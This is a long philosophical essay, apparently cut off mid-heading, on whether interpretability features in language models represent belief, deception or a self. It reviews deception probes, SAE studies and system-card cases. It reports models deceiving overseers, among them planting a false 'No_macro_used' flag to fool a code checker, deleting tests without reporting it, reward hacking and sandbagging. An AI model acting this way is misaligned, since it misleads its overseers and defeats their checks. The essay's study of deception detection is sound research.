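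A model can also represent the truth accurately without using it. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) compared probes with models' answers about negated statements. The probes recovered the truth almost perfectly in every model, but several base models, which had learned only to predict text, did not use it in their answers. Further training as assistants fixed this, largely by changing how the models read out what they already represented. If belief requires use, this training may have given the models beliefs about the statements while adding little information about them.

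Context can reverse a truth direction. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) found a direction in Gemma 3 27B that separated correct from incorrect yes-or-no answers. They then told the model that it was "opposite day" and gave it a few examples of reversed answers. Wrong answers now lay further along the "factual" direction than right ones, so the direction may have tracked which answer the situation called for. They therefore trained a new probe on examples with and without opposite day, to find a direction that worked the same way in both.

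This more robust direction also reversed after a scripted conversation in which the model praises the spiritual power of chakras and ends up describing itself as a god. It reversed for questions about chakras, but answers to basic science questions stayed in roughly their usual positions along it. The model's accuracy changed similarly, falling from 78% to 0% on chakras but only from 99% to 95% on general facts.

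People change their beliefs too, but normally in response to evidence, and a script the model didn't write is poor evidence about chakras. Lampinen and colleagues think the model was playing a role. When two copies of a model argued in a script about whether they were conscious, the representations switched back and forth with the speaker. But a science-fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun changed them very little, so the direction doesn't mark whatever the text describes as true. It may mark what is true according to the character the model is playing, which would be closer to supposition than to belief.

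### Different beliefs that lead to the same choices

The umbrella example shows that we need to know what a model wants before we can infer its beliefs from its behaviour. In decision theory, the trade-off between belief and desire is exact. Let p(s) be the probability that an agent gives to a state of the world s, and let u(a, s) be the value it places on doing a in that state. The agent chooses the act with the highest expected utility:

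EU(a) = Σₛ p(s) u(a, s)

Now take any other probabilities p′(s) that are above zero wherever p(s) is, and adjust the utilities to match:

u′(a, s) = u(a, s) p(s) / p′(s)

The product p′(s) u′(a, s) equals p(s) u(a, s) in every state, so every act has the same expected utility as before. *Identification of misreported beliefs* (2021) uses the two-state version of this result to conclude that ordinary choice data can't identify an agent's beliefs.

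Suppose an AI agent has to send a contract and can use the address on file or ask the user first. The table describes two agents that make the same choices.

| | Address is right | Address is wrong | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Confident agent:** probability | 0.9 | 0.1 | |
| Value of sending | 10 | −40 | 5 |
| Value of asking | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| **Uncertain agent:** probability | 0.5 | 0.5 | |
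| Value of sending | 18 | −8 | 5 |
| Value of asking | 7.2 | 0.8 | 4 |

Both agents send the contract. The confident agent sends it because it thinks the address is probably right. The uncertain agent has no idea whether the address is right, but cares much less about what happens if it is wrong. Anyone supervising them would want to know which agent they had, because the uncertain one is reckless, while the confident one is well informed if its confidence is justified.

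Watching the agents learn doesn't help tell them apart either. Suppose they see a warning that is twice as likely to appear if the address is wrong as if it is right. The confident agent's probability that the address is right falls to about 0.82, and the uncertain agent's falls to 0.33. Both now prefer to ask. Their choices continue to match because evidence multiplies the odds by the same factor for both agents, so the difference in their utilities still makes up for the difference in their beliefs.

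Economists often settle the matter by assuming that the value of an outcome doesn't depend on the state. This would favour the confident agent, who values asking at 4 either way. *Belief identification by proxy* (2023) accepts the assumption for predicting choices, since the rival models all predict the same ones. But to find out what someone believes, we need to be confident that they have no stake in which state is real. Otherwise the error can be large. In an example from *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities* (2022), choices that suggest a 90% belief in the first state under this assumption also fit a 10% belief, if the utilities give the first state 81 times as much weight as the second.

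The choices may not even show that the agent's degrees of belief are probabilities. Zynda, in *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief*, points out that the same preferences also fit degrees of belief that break the laws of probability, unless we assume that the agent maximises expected utility. *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* adds that two descriptions of an agent that fit the same preferences sometimes mean the same thing and sometimes describe different psychological states. The confident and uncertain agents seem to differ psychologically, because one expects the address to be right and the other does not.

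### Finding probabilities inside a model

Looking inside the agent might give us a reason to prefer one description. If it stored only the products of probability and value (9, −4, 3.6 and 0.4), its internal workings would not favour either description. If it stored 0.9 in one place and the values 10, −40 and 4 in another, and then multiplied them, this would favour describing it as confident.

We would still need a reason to call the 0.9 a probability and not a measure of how much the agent cares about that state. A probability should change with evidence about the address, but not when we give the agent a new goal. The agent should also use it in other decisions and to make predictions, such as how often its messages will bounce. Someone defending the other reading could treat a prediction as one more act, and claim that the agent cares more about predicting well when the address is right.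 We would reject that reading because the preference is very odd, but this relies on charity, since the predictions fit both readings.

Researchers have found variables inside language models that behave like probabilities when the models predict sequences. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave six open models long sequences of letters generated by artificial processes. Each process moves between hidden states that affect which letter comes next. An ideal observer would keep a running probability for each hidden state, and the researchers call this set of probabilities the belief state. Linear probes recovered it from the models' activations with a peak R² between 0.83 and 0.99, where 1 is perfect.

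The activations contained more than the probabilities for the next letter, at least in processes where those probabilities can be distinguished from the belief state. When the researchers changed the relevant part of the activations to an unrelated belief state, predictions became much worse, while interventions that kept the correct belief state did little harm. This is good evidence of accuracy and use. The evidence of uniformity is weaker, because a probe fitted to one process worked poorly on very different processes. The beliefs are also only about the state of a letter generator, in a task where the model has no obvious stake.

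In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) show why it may be a mistake to look for a belief in a single direction. They gave Llama 3.2 1B lists of numbers drawn from a bell-shaped distribution. After about a hundred numbers, the model's predictions roughly matched the distribution. Its activations lay along one curve as the mean varied and along another as the spread varied. A probe trained to tell one mean from a slightly higher one worked less well on pairs of means further along the curve.

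The curve also affects steering. Sarfati and colleagues pushed activations in a straight line from those for a mean of 300 towards those for a mean of 700. When the predicted mean reached 500, the predicted spread was much too large. Moving along the curve kept the spread closer to the correct value. An analyst who steered in a straight line, intending to change only the model's estimate of the mean, would also have changed its estimate of the spread. Still, position on a known curve could satisfy Herrmann and Levinstein's standard of uniformity, which doesn't require a single direction.

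Good performance on artificial sequences doesn't guarantee sensible degrees of belief elsewhere. Laubrock also asked models whether texts were written by a human or an AI, and told them how common AI texts were. An ideal observer would adjust its log-odds by exactly the change in the stated log-odds. Base models adjusted too little, and most models with further training adjusted too much.

### Whether a single feature can be a belief

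According to holism about belief, no state is a belief on its own. Herrmann and Levinstein cite Davidson's view that isolated "beliefs" that don't cohere with others would not be beliefs. Someone who believes that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris will normally also believe that visitors to the tower must go to Paris, and that Paris has a famous tower. If a feature had no such connections, it would be hard to say why it was a belief about the tower's location and not just an association between two names.

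In an experiment that Chalmers describes, only some of these connections appeared. Researchers edited a language model so that it continued "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome" instead of "Paris". The edited model also advised people to fly to Rome to see the tower, but it did not continue "Rome has a tower called" with the Eiffel Tower. A holist could say that the edit produced something only partly like a belief.

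Under holism, a feature could still be the part of a network that carries a particular belief, as long as the rest of the network connects it to other contents in the right way. But we can't identify the belief from the feature alone, because the same direction in a network with different connections might carry a different belief or none.

Chalmers doesn't discuss holism by name, but his generalised attitudes suggest another reply. They are looser than ordinary beliefs, and even a thermostat can have them without a web of other beliefs. Contents needn't be structured like sentences either, since a mouse's map of its surroundings can be right or wrong. Chalmers thinks several notions are close to our word "belief", and that disputes about which one is real belief are partly verbal.

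This answers the holist who says that we can't attribute anything belief-like to a simple system. But the looser notion requires fewer connections, which leaves more interpretations open. We could say that the thermostat represents the temperature of the room, the temperature of its own sensor or how far a metal strip has bent, and little in its behaviour favours one of these over the others. A system that also predicted the weather and checked whether its sensor was faulty would give us better reasons to choose, because the connections that holists require for belief also do much to narrow down a belief's content.

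### Answers that change with the prompt

Even a rich web of connections may not give a system a settled view on every question. Chalmers suggests that a language model has a belief where it consistently gives the same answer, whether right or wrong. Where the answer depends on the prompt, he compares the model to people in a state the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel calls in-between believing. For example, someone who half remembers a colleague's name may get it right in the office and wrong at a party. It would be misleading to say simply that this person does or doesn't know the name.

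Gemma's answers about chakras fit this description quite well, as they were mostly correct without a preceding conversation and all wrong after the scripted one. But a change in answers isn't enough to show that the model's view has changed. On opposite day, when the prompt asked for wrong answers, the model's accuracy on general facts fell to 12%. This doesn't show that it had lost its view of those facts, since a model needs some information about the right answer to get it wrong so reliably. To tell the cases apart, we have to find out why the answers changed, for example by giving the model a task in the same conversation that it can do well only by relying on the facts.

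If the model relies on a claim in some contexts and on its denial in others, we can still describe exactly what it does in each. For example, a thought log could record that the model treats the claim as true when a user asks directly and as false when it plays a certain character. But there may be no further fact about whether the model believes the claim independently of context.

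## What features labelled "deception" and "self" would have to represent

A model can't deceive anyone without having beliefs. If deception is intentionally causing someone to have a false belief, a deceiver also needs an intention about someone else's belief. Suppose a dealer winds back a car's odometer from 150,000 kilometres to 60,000. The dealer believes that the car has done 150,000, intends the buyer to believe that it has done 60,000, and expects the buyer to trust the odometer. It wouldn't be deception if the dealer sincerely thought that 60,000 was right, or expected the buyer to see the trick and laugh.

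Lying is related to deception but different from it. Williams and colleagues describe lying as stating something false to someone without believing it. People can deceive without lying, as a footballer does with a feint, and they can say false things without doing either, as in jokes and fiction.

A feature has only one activation on each token. That number could at most indicate that the model is misleading somebody, but not which claim is false or who is supposed to believe it. To show that a model is deceiving a user, we would also have to find the states in the model that represent the claim, whether it is true, and its intended effect on the user.

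A looser definition would avoid these requirements. We might say a model deceives its users if its answers keep misleading them in a predictable way, whatever happens inside the model. But as Williams and colleagues point out, the hope of detecting deception from a model's internals depends on the richer definition. Under the looser one, we only need to look at the model's answers and their effects on users.

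They also imagine one circuit that hides from regulators a model's ability to write malware, and another that withholds the home addresses of public figures. Standard interpretability methods might flag both as deceptive because both conceal information. But a model that openly declines to give an address doesn't cause anyone to believe anything false, so "concealment" would be a better label for what they share.

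### Rival readings of a "deception" feature

A feature that is active on passages about lying could represent the topic of lying, fiction, role-play, the falsity of a sentence, or the model's own intention to mislead. The table gives a test case for each reading and shows when we should expect the feature to be active.

| Test case | Text about lying | Fiction | Role-play | False sentence | Intention to mislead |
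|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model accurately summarises a report on a fraud trial | active | inactive | inactive | inactive | inactive |
| It narrates a story about an honest family at a picnic | inactive | active | inactive | unclear | inactive |
| It talks like a pirate while giving the correct capital of Peru | inactive | inactive | active | inactive | inactive |
| It repeats a common misconception that it takes to be true | inactive | inactive | inactive | active | inactive |
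| It deletes a failing test and truthfully says "All the tests pass", so that the user will think the program works | inactive | inactive | inactive | inactive | active |

We can normally tell two readings apart with the test case for either one. To tell the fiction reading from the false-sentence reading, however, we need the misconception, because it is debatable whether a sentence in a story is false. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, raise this problem for attempts to detect falsehood instead of deception.

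We can also tell the model that the user has already seen that the test was deleted. Saying "All the tests pass" would then no longer mislead the user, so a feature for the intention to mislead should become less active, while a feature for the topic of deleted tests should stay as active as before. Smith and colleagues suggest a similar check for a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then plays in the garden. If the dog keeps whining when its owner is clearly sceptical, it has probably learned only that whining opens the door.

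An analyst can easily write the first four test cases. The last one requires a model that really intends to mislead, and we have to know that it does before we can use the case to test the feature.

### How laboratories describe what they find

"Scaling Monosemanticity" (2024) describes an attempt to correct an untruthful answer from Claude 3 Sonnet by steering. Asked to forget a word, the model claimed to have done so, although a model of this kind can't forget part of its input. A feature for internal conflicts and dilemmas was active just before the answer. Clamping this feature at twice its maximum activation led the model to reveal the word and explain that it could not forget it. Clamping a feature for openness and honesty also led to an accurate answer.

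They presented this as a case study in detecting deception. The steered answer shows that the information was available to the model, but not that the model was using it when it first claimed to have forgotten. The model may have been wrong about its own abilities, or playing along with an odd request.

Anthropic has since used these tools in its safety assessments. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes its use of mechanistic interpretability tools as a first for such an assessment, and the Claude Opus 4.6 card lists SAE features among the "practical tools for investigating model behavior".

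One case from the Claude Mythos Preview card comes close to meeting the full definition of deception. The model had to complete a task without using macros, which are small programs inside a document. It used macros anyway and added an unused variable called "No_macro_used", set to "True". Anthropic had trained another model to translate activations into text, and its translations at this point included "trick to obscure intent from code-checking heuristics". The first model's own text did not mention a checker.

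The model made a false statement just after writing the macros, and there is some evidence that it represented an audience. The evidence that it intended to deceive is weaker. Anthropic warns that the translations may contain invented details, and did not test whether the representation of a checker affected what the model wrote. The model might have learned to add signs of compliance without aiming to convince anyone.

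In another case, the model deleted a test file and didn't mention this in its report. About a tenth of the tokens had translations that referred to grading, but the researchers found no SAE feature for grading. They suspect the dictionary was too small to include one. If so, the absence of a "deception" feature would be poor evidence that a model is honest.

The wording in these documents sometimes goes further than the evidence. A "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" feature was active when Mythos Preview emptied some files because it had no tool for deleting them. Anthropic describes the model as ignoring a restriction that it "internally represents as morally wrong". But a feature for guilt could also be active because the situation resembles stories in which people feel guilty. Anthropic is more careful in the same document about the blocked permission setting, saying that the features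 did not show that the model thought its workaround was wrong.

*Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, is about models that get a high score by cheating on a task. The title attributes knowledge to the models, but the finding is that a clear internal signal accompanies the cheating. This signal could be the model's recognition that it is cheating, or it could reflect something about the kind of work cheating involves.

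Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) write in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* that Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes "believed, but did not say" that somebody was testing it. This has better support than most such statements, because there is also evidence that models use the relevant internal features. When Anthropic inhibited directions for awareness of testing in an early version of Mythos Preview, the model misbehaved moderately more often in tests. Anthropic had found the same in earlier models. Inhibiting random directions had smaller effects.

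### Linear probes for deception

In 2025, the safety organisation Apollo Research trained several kinds of deception probe on Llama 3.3 70B. According to *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), logistic regression, a standard linear classifier, worked best at telling deceptive answers from unrelated text, and did about as well at telling them from honest answers. The tests included a simulated trader that conceals insider trading and a model that deliberately does badly on safety tests (sandbagging).

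Apollo's training data combined an instruction to be honest or deceptive with the beginning of a factual statement. The probe learned from the activations on the last few tokens, before the statement was complete. Another possible interpretation is therefore that it learned to detect an instruction to deceive, which is absent when a model deceives on its own initiative.

Apollo reported that the probe caught at least 96% of deceptive answers with a false alarm rate of 1%. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, repeated the work and found a mistake in the code that set the threshold. After they corrected it, the probe caught 73.2%.

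*Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) reports how well a probe trained on role-play transfers to other cases in Llama 3.1 8B. Its AUROC (0.5 is chance) was 0.706 on reports that concealed insider trading and 0.606 on sandbagging. Restricting the probe to selected interpretable directions raised these scores to 0.881 and 0.662. A search for the best directions reached 0.832 on sandbagging, so the activations contained more useful information than the probe used. But a language model wrote the descriptions of the interpretable directions by comparing the examples that most activated them, and no intervention tested those descriptions.

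*The Secret Agenda* (2025) describes attempts to use SAE features instead. The features failed to detect deception in a game but showed some clear patterns on 149 prompts about insider trading. However, the researchers sorted the insider-trading answers by whether the model made the trade, only found it, or refused. A model can trade illegally without deceiving the person it is talking to, so these patterns might represent compliance or illegality.

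Cooney and colleagues also tested probes on models they had trained to keep a secret. One model reasons privately that the user is female and uses feminine forms when translating the user's sentences into French, but denies having any information about the user's gender when asked directly. The table compares the median balanced accuracy of three detectors on prompted lies and on these trained lies. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies and the share of honest answers that a detector classifies correctly.

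| Detector | What it measures | Prompted lies | Trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo-style probe | Activations during the answer | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| "Did you lie?" probe | Activations when the model answers a follow-up question about whether it lied | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Unrelated questions | Probabilities of "yes" and "no" in answer to 50 unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

The Apollo-style probe still had an AUROC of 0.75 on trained lies, where guessing would score 0.5, so its scores carried some information, but the threshold no longer worked. It also did poorly when the model kept the gender secret because of a prompt rather than training. The label "deception" therefore seems too broad for what this probe detects. The "Did you lie?" probe scored 0.85 on the same prompted secret, so the training probably caused that probe's drop.

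A language model that read the private reasoning as well as the answers scored 0.82 on trained lies. But to check that the tested models held the secret belief, the researchers had kept only responses whose reasoning showed clear signs of it, which gave this detector an advantage.

### The ground-truth problem

To calculate any of these scores, researchers need examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. Smith and colleagues argue that nobody has good enough examples of strategic deception, in which a system systematically tries to cause a false belief in order to achieve a goal. Labelling an example requires a judgment about the model's beliefs and goals, which the detector was supposed to provide.

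Misleading behaviour can be much simpler than strategic deception. A stick insect looks like a stick whatever its predators think. An opossum plays dead only when threatened, but it does so by instinct. But a poker player who bluffs acts on a view of what the opponent will believe. A model trained to give wrong answers to users called Alice may be more like the opossum, since it could be responding to the name without aiming to make Alice believe anything.

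It is also hard to tell deception from role-play. In one test that Smith and colleagues discuss, the system prompt casts the model as an agent guarding documents under the White House. There has been a breach, and the president asks whether everything is secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro told him that it was, but it also described itself snapping to attention, as if writing a scene. When the researchers asked Gemini who had most likely written prompts like this one, it often named AI safety researchers. The answer may therefore be role-play, even if a benchmark counts it as dishonest.

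In another case, a user asked for a single-letter answer and said that a correct one would help build a weapon. Gemma 3 27B often gave the wrong letter and then explained that it had done so deliberately. The model had some information about the right answer, but someone trying to mislead the user would be unlikely to add that explanation.

A prompt may also change what a model believes. Researchers often record a model's answer in a neutral context and assume that it believes the same thing in other contexts. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the model sometimes asserts claims "it knows to be false" when a system prompt asks it to. If the evidence of that knowledge comes from other prompts, researchers still have to show that the model has the same knowledge under this system prompt.

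With animals, we can often infer beliefs from actions because we know roughly what they want, such as food or safety. Smith and colleagues point out that we know much less about what a language model wants, if it wants anything, so both its beliefs and its goals are uncertain. If a model only converses, we also have few actions to compare with its words. They accept that some indeterminacy may remain even with good evidence. For example, if I say I left my keycard at home, there may be no fact about whether I believe it is on the bed, in a coat pocket or just somewhere in the house.

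Cooney and colleagues partly solve the problem by testing whether a secret belief affects what a model does when it isn't asked about the belief. On new tasks where the user's gender mattered, their two kinds of model acted on the trained belief in 60% and 78% of cases. This makes it more plausible that the models are lying when they deny the belief. But, as Cooney and colleagues acknowledge, showing that a model has a hidden belief is itself a kind of lie detection, so they can only build test cases from lies that are already detectable in some way.

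### Four candidates for "self"

For deception, the main difficulty is showing that a model has the attitudes that deception requires. A "self" feature might represent the word "I", the assistant character, the running instance producing a conversation, or the trained weights that many instances share, so we also have to ask which of these it is about.

The word "I" in a model's output can refer to different things. In a novel, it refers to the narrator. If two instances of one model exchange messages, and each uses "I" for itself and "you" for the other, the two words can't both refer to the weights or to a character that the instances share. According to Anthropic, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 have identical weights but different safeguards. "I can help with this biology question" might be true in one model's output and false in the other's, so the weights and the character together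 don't always determine whether a sentence about "me" is true.

Smith and colleagues gave Gemini a system prompt saying that it was Qwen, another company's model, and found it very hard to get Gemini to drop the claim. When they told it to pretend to be Qwen, the effect was much weaker. They think the first prompt changed Gemini's belief about its identity. On that view, "I am Qwen" is a sincere mistake rather than deception if "I" refers to the weights, and it may even be true if "I" refers to the character that the prompt sets up.

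The self-related features that researchers found in Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024 are mostly consistent with representing a character. One was active on dialogue between people and assistants, including job interviews and conversations with chatbots. When the researchers clamped it to minus two times its maximum activation, the model dropped its usual persona and answered more like a human. Questions about the model itself also activated features for robots, consciousness, entrapment and ghosts. The researchers warned against reading much into these activations, since a model could use its features for emotions to say that it has none.

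### First-person thoughts

The philosopher John Perry described following a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn bag, until he realised that he was the shopper. He had already believed that the shopper with the torn bag was making a mess, and this belief was about him. But he stopped to fix the bag only when he came to believe "I am making a mess". Believing that the shopper who fitted some other description was making a mess would not have led him to stop, unless he also believed that he fitted that description.

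David Lewis made a similar point with two gods who know every fact about their world. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, while the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Neither knows which god he is. If a proposition is a set of possible worlds, they have no proposition left to learn. Lewis concluded that having a belief means ascribing a property to oneself. We can represent the belief's content as a set of pairs, each made up of a world and an individual in it, often with a time added. The content of "I am on the tallest mountain" is the set of all pairs in which the individual is on the tallest mountain of that world.

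A feature for the assistant character would resemble Perry's thought about the shopper. Suppose a model reads a log stating that "Agent 7" has left a password in a public file. The model may represent this accurately and predict what Agent 7 will do next, as it would for anyone in a story. But if the model is Agent 7 and doesn't represent that it is, it has no special reason to be the one who removes the password. A first-person thought would connect the problem to the actions this instance can take.

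We can test whether a "self" feature represents the assistant character or the first person by showing the model a transcript of another assistant with the same name and manner. A character feature should be active on the other assistant's turns, but a first-person feature should not. We can also change the name of the agent the model is running as. A first-person feature should still track the instance that can act, whatever its name. Even if a feature passed both tests, we could still read it as "whoever speaks next", much as "mine" in the Othello model could be read as "the player about to move".

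### Steering "deception" and claims of experience

Both labels matter in the experiments that Berg and colleagues report in *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*. They told models to focus on their own focus and keep feeding their output back into their input, then asked what the direct subjective experience was, if any. GPT, Claude and Gemini models claimed an experience in 66% to 100% of trials. Under three control conditions, these models almost never did, except for Claude 4 Opus, which also claimed experience without any special instruction.

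They then steered Llama 3.3 70B with features whose labels included "Acts of deception and dishonesty" and "The assistant is actively roleplaying a character or persona", changing two to four of the features together in each trial. After giving the model the same instruction to focus, they asked whether it was conscious and told it to answer honestly. The model said yes in 96% of trials when they suppressed the features and in 16% when they strengthened them.

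Strengthening the role-play features made the model claim to have experiences less often, whereas it should have done so more often if the claims were role-play. Berg and colleagues take this to suggest that the model may be role-playing when it denies having experiences. They also steered the features on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions. The average score was 0.44 with the features suppressed and 0.20 with them strengthened. They suggest that the features may concern honesty in general, but they don't claim that the model is conscious.

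One rival explanation is that companies train models to deny being conscious, and suppressing the features weakens the effect of this training. Berg and colleagues reply that steering had little effect on how readily the model produced violent, sexual or political content, and never led it to claim experience under the control prompts. This makes a general weakening of training unlikely. But suppression could still weaken a narrower trained tendency to deny experience, if the model also claims experience only when the self-referential prompt makes that a natural thing to say.

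Strengthening a feature may also fail to produce more of what its label describes. Anthropic found that strongly increasing an "unsafe and risky code" feature in Mythos Preview made the model stop and refuse a risky search for passwords. The feature seemed to represent both the act and the judgment that it was bad. Strengthening "deception" might similarly make a model wary of dishonest claims, including claims to be conscious. This could explain the denials, but not the lower TruthfulQA scores, since a more careful model should have scored higher.

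The TruthfulQA result compares suppressing the features with strengthening them, so much of the gap could come from strengthening making answers worse, rather than from suppression making the model more honest. A wrong answer may also be a misconception the model has absorbed, and not a lie.

Berg and colleagues also accept that models might imitate human descriptions of experience without representing this as role-play. Suppressing role-play features would then not affect the imitation. They point out that different companies' models described the state in similar terms, but the average similarity was only 0.657, compared with 0.628 for models writing about Roman history. Models trained on similar text and given the same unusual instruction might well respond alike.

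Even an honest answer could be wrong, because honesty only requires a model to report what it believes. Cooney and colleagues found that Llama 3.3 70B has limited ability to report on its own states. The question "Are you subjectively conscious in this moment?" also doesn't specify what "you" refers to. "In this moment" suggests the running instance, while denials that begin "As an AI language model" seem to be about a kind of system. An affirmation and a denial may therefore not be about the same thing.

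### What experiments on introspection and personas favour

Several experiments from 2025 test whether models can report facts about themselves that we can check. Berg and colleagues describe work by Lindsey in which researchers inject a concept into a model's activations, and the model can sometimes detect and report the change. This favours interpreting "self" as the running instance, because two runs can have the same weights, character and prompt and differ only in the injection. If the model reports a change only in the run with the injection, the report depends on that run's activations.

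Detecting an injection in itself does not show that the model has a first-person thought. A smoke alarm responds to smoke in its own room and not to smoke next door, without representing the room as its own. The evidence for a first-person thought would be stronger if the model used what it detected to correct its own reasoning, but did not do so when it only read that another instance had received an injection.

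Betley and colleagues, also in 2025, found that models trained to follow a hidden policy could describe it without seeing examples of it. The policy came from a change to the weights and would affect every instance, so these reports are better read as describing the weights or a lasting character than a single run. Training that changes how the model behaves also changes its character, so the experiment doesn't distinguish the character from the weights.

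Persona directions are some evidence that features labelled "self" represent the character the model plays. Anthropic finds these directions by prompting models to act with different personalities and comparing the activations. Steering an earlier version of Mythos Preview towards "cautious", "analytical" or "perfectionist" made it deliberate more and take fewer destructive actions, such as deleting files that nobody had asked it to delete. The directions linked to rigour were also more active in the trained assistant than in the base model. These results show that the directions affect how the model acts, but a model can be cautious without representing itself as cautious, just as it can flatter people without having a concept of flattery.

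The question of whose state a feature represents is especially clear for emotion directions. Anthropic derives them from stories about characters who feel an emotion, so the method doesn't distinguish one's own emotion from somebody else's. In its welfare assessment of Mythos Preview, which focuses mainly on the assistant character, Anthropic found that representations of negative emotion were strongly active when users were in distress. A "distress" feature that is active in such a conversation may represent the user's distress, the assistant's response to it, or both. We could test this by comparing the feature's activity when a distressed user talks to a calm assistant with its activity when a calm user talks to a distressed assistant.

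## What a label says if several interpretations fit equally well

Most rival labels make different predictions, so a good enough experiment could distinguish between them. But suppose several interpretations still fit after we have run every useful experiment. Imagine a model that writes advertisements for a car dealer, and whose activations place each claim on a curve from 0 (frank) to 10 (misleading). "The best little car in town" is at 2. "Nobody has ever complained to me about this car" is at 5, because it is true but the car arrived only yesterday. "This car has never been in a crash", which is false, is at 9.

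Three analysts train dictionaries that are equally accurate, sparse and stable. Each dictionary has a feature that its analyst calls "deception", but the three features start at 4, 6 and 8 on the curve, so the half-truth about complaints activates only the first. Views about interpretation differ on whether the model represents the half-truth as deception.

### One right interpretation that we may not know

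Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, hold that if a network does well on new data, it contains an explanation of its own behaviour that researchers can extract. They reason that the network must have picked up some of the regularities in the data, such as those in a pendulum's swing. They call the steps by which the network gets from input to output its ur-explanation. In their view, a researcher's account is faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps match the network's activations at each layer.

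The longer version of *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* adapts a well-known argument for believing in electrons: it would be a miracle if physics predicted so much and were far from the truth. The paper argues that it would also be a miracle if networks did so well on new data without representing anything in the world, or if a researcher's account predicted a network's activations layer by layer without resembling its computation. It concludes that the ur-explanation is unique. On this view, at most one of our analysts has put the boundary in the same place as the model, even if nobody ever learns which one.

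The argument gives good reason to think a successful account is roughly right, but weaker reason to think only one account is. Three accounts could all resemble the computation and all succeed. Méloux and colleagues suggest that people assume there is a single explanation partly because they like an account that unifies what they have observed and dislike being left with several. They also point out that explanations with different purposes or levels of detail can coexist without conflict, so they kept purpose and level of detail the same when they looked for rival explanations of their small networks.

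Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that the best explanation depends on the interpreter's concepts and aims. Someone who needs a guarantee about a model's behaviour needs a more precise explanation than someone who wants to steer it roughly. This is compatible with a single ur-explanation, just as two maps of one city at different scales can both be accurate. But the word "deception" might then appear in only one of the two explanations.

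Lewis Smith doubts what he calls the strong feature hypothesis, which holds that a network's whole computation consists of operations on directions that each stand for something people can understand. A program that repeats a step may need a counter that doesn't correspond to anything in its input or output. A chess program that searches far ahead may prefer one move to another without representing a reason for the preference. Similarly, a model could mislead people through many small habits, none of which represents deception. There could still be one correct account of how our model writes advertisements, with no "deception" feature in it, so this doesn't show that several interpretations are right.

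### No fact beyond the fit

Quine would say that no fact determines which of the three boundaries is the model's. Neural networks strengthen his case in one respect. With a human speaker, we can always suspect that the answer is in a part of the brain we haven't examined. But Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare interpretability researchers to a physicist who can measure and manipulate every atom. If we know every weight, every activation and the whole training history, and three interpretations still fit, it is hard to say what further fact could make one of them right.

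This view still rules out labels that clearly don't fit, such as "onion soup". Interpretations that fit everything the model would do in any situation must agree on what it will do next, so the dealer's customers are no worse off if there is no fact about whether the model counts the half-truth as deception.

It is hard to know whether several interpretations really fit equally well, because a test nobody has run yet might distinguish them. The circuits for copying rare and common words looked like rival mechanisms until researchers tried each on the other's words. When interpretations seem tied, David Lewis would say that we haven't yet found all the constraints. His attitude seems more useful in practice, since somebody who decides too early that there is no fact about which interpretation is right may stop looking for the test that would reveal one.

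### What all acceptable interpretations share

We could instead credit the model only with what is true on every acceptable interpretation, which is one of the options Lewis considered for Karl. The table applies this to two claims about the car advertisements.

| Claim | Feature starts at 4 | Feature starts at 6 | Feature starts at 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model places the half-truth between the boast and the lie | true | true | true |
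| The model puts the half-truth in the same category as the lie | true | false | false |

The first claim holds whichever dictionary we use, so we can attribute it to the model, but the second depends on the dictionary. This approach is attractive because we learn something without choosing between the dictionaries. It also fits the evidence that groups of features reappear across training runs more reliably than single features do.

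But sometimes interpretations agree on a claim only because they were produced by the same kind of method. All three interpretations include a boundary between deception and milder claims, although they disagree about where it is. They all include one only because each analyst used a method that cuts the curve into pieces. An interpretation that describes the curve as a whole would not include a boundary.

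We also need to know when two interpretations are really different. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, treat interpretations as equivalent if any model that fits one also fits the other. They use this to compare two models without interpreting either. They make variants of each model by changing parts that don't matter for the task, then check whether the model's internal representations are closer to its own variant's or to the other model's. The score is 0 if the variant's are always closer and 1 if each is closer about half the time, in which case the models probably share an interpretation.

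They tested the score on models that decide whether a list contains each of the numbers from 1 to 10 exactly once. They built six solutions by hand and made 100 models of each. Four solutions sort the list first and then check it in different ways. For example, one checks that the differences between neighbouring numbers are all equal, and another that odd and even numbers alternate. The other two look for duplicates without sorting. The sorting solutions averaged 0.43 when compared with one another, but only 0.01 when compared with the two that don't sort.

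If a single model fitted all four sorting solutions equally well, we could still say "it sorts the list", but not "it compares the differences between neighbours". The solutions don't actually fit equally well, though. Sun and Toneva built each into separate models, and the solution that uses differences, as they describe it, would also accept a list of ten identical numbers.

Their theory also shows a limit to crediting a model with what all interpretations share. They prove that, unless we first fix a level of detail, any two models with the same outputs on a task are equivalent, because we can describe each as a single step from input to output. If we allow descriptions that coarse, our interpretations of the car model agree only on what it writes. If we allow proxy functions, we can't even say that the curve is about misleading people. So we have to decide which interpretations are acceptable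 before we can find what they share, and we need constraints like Lewis's to justify that decision.

### Whether dictionaries are like temperature scales

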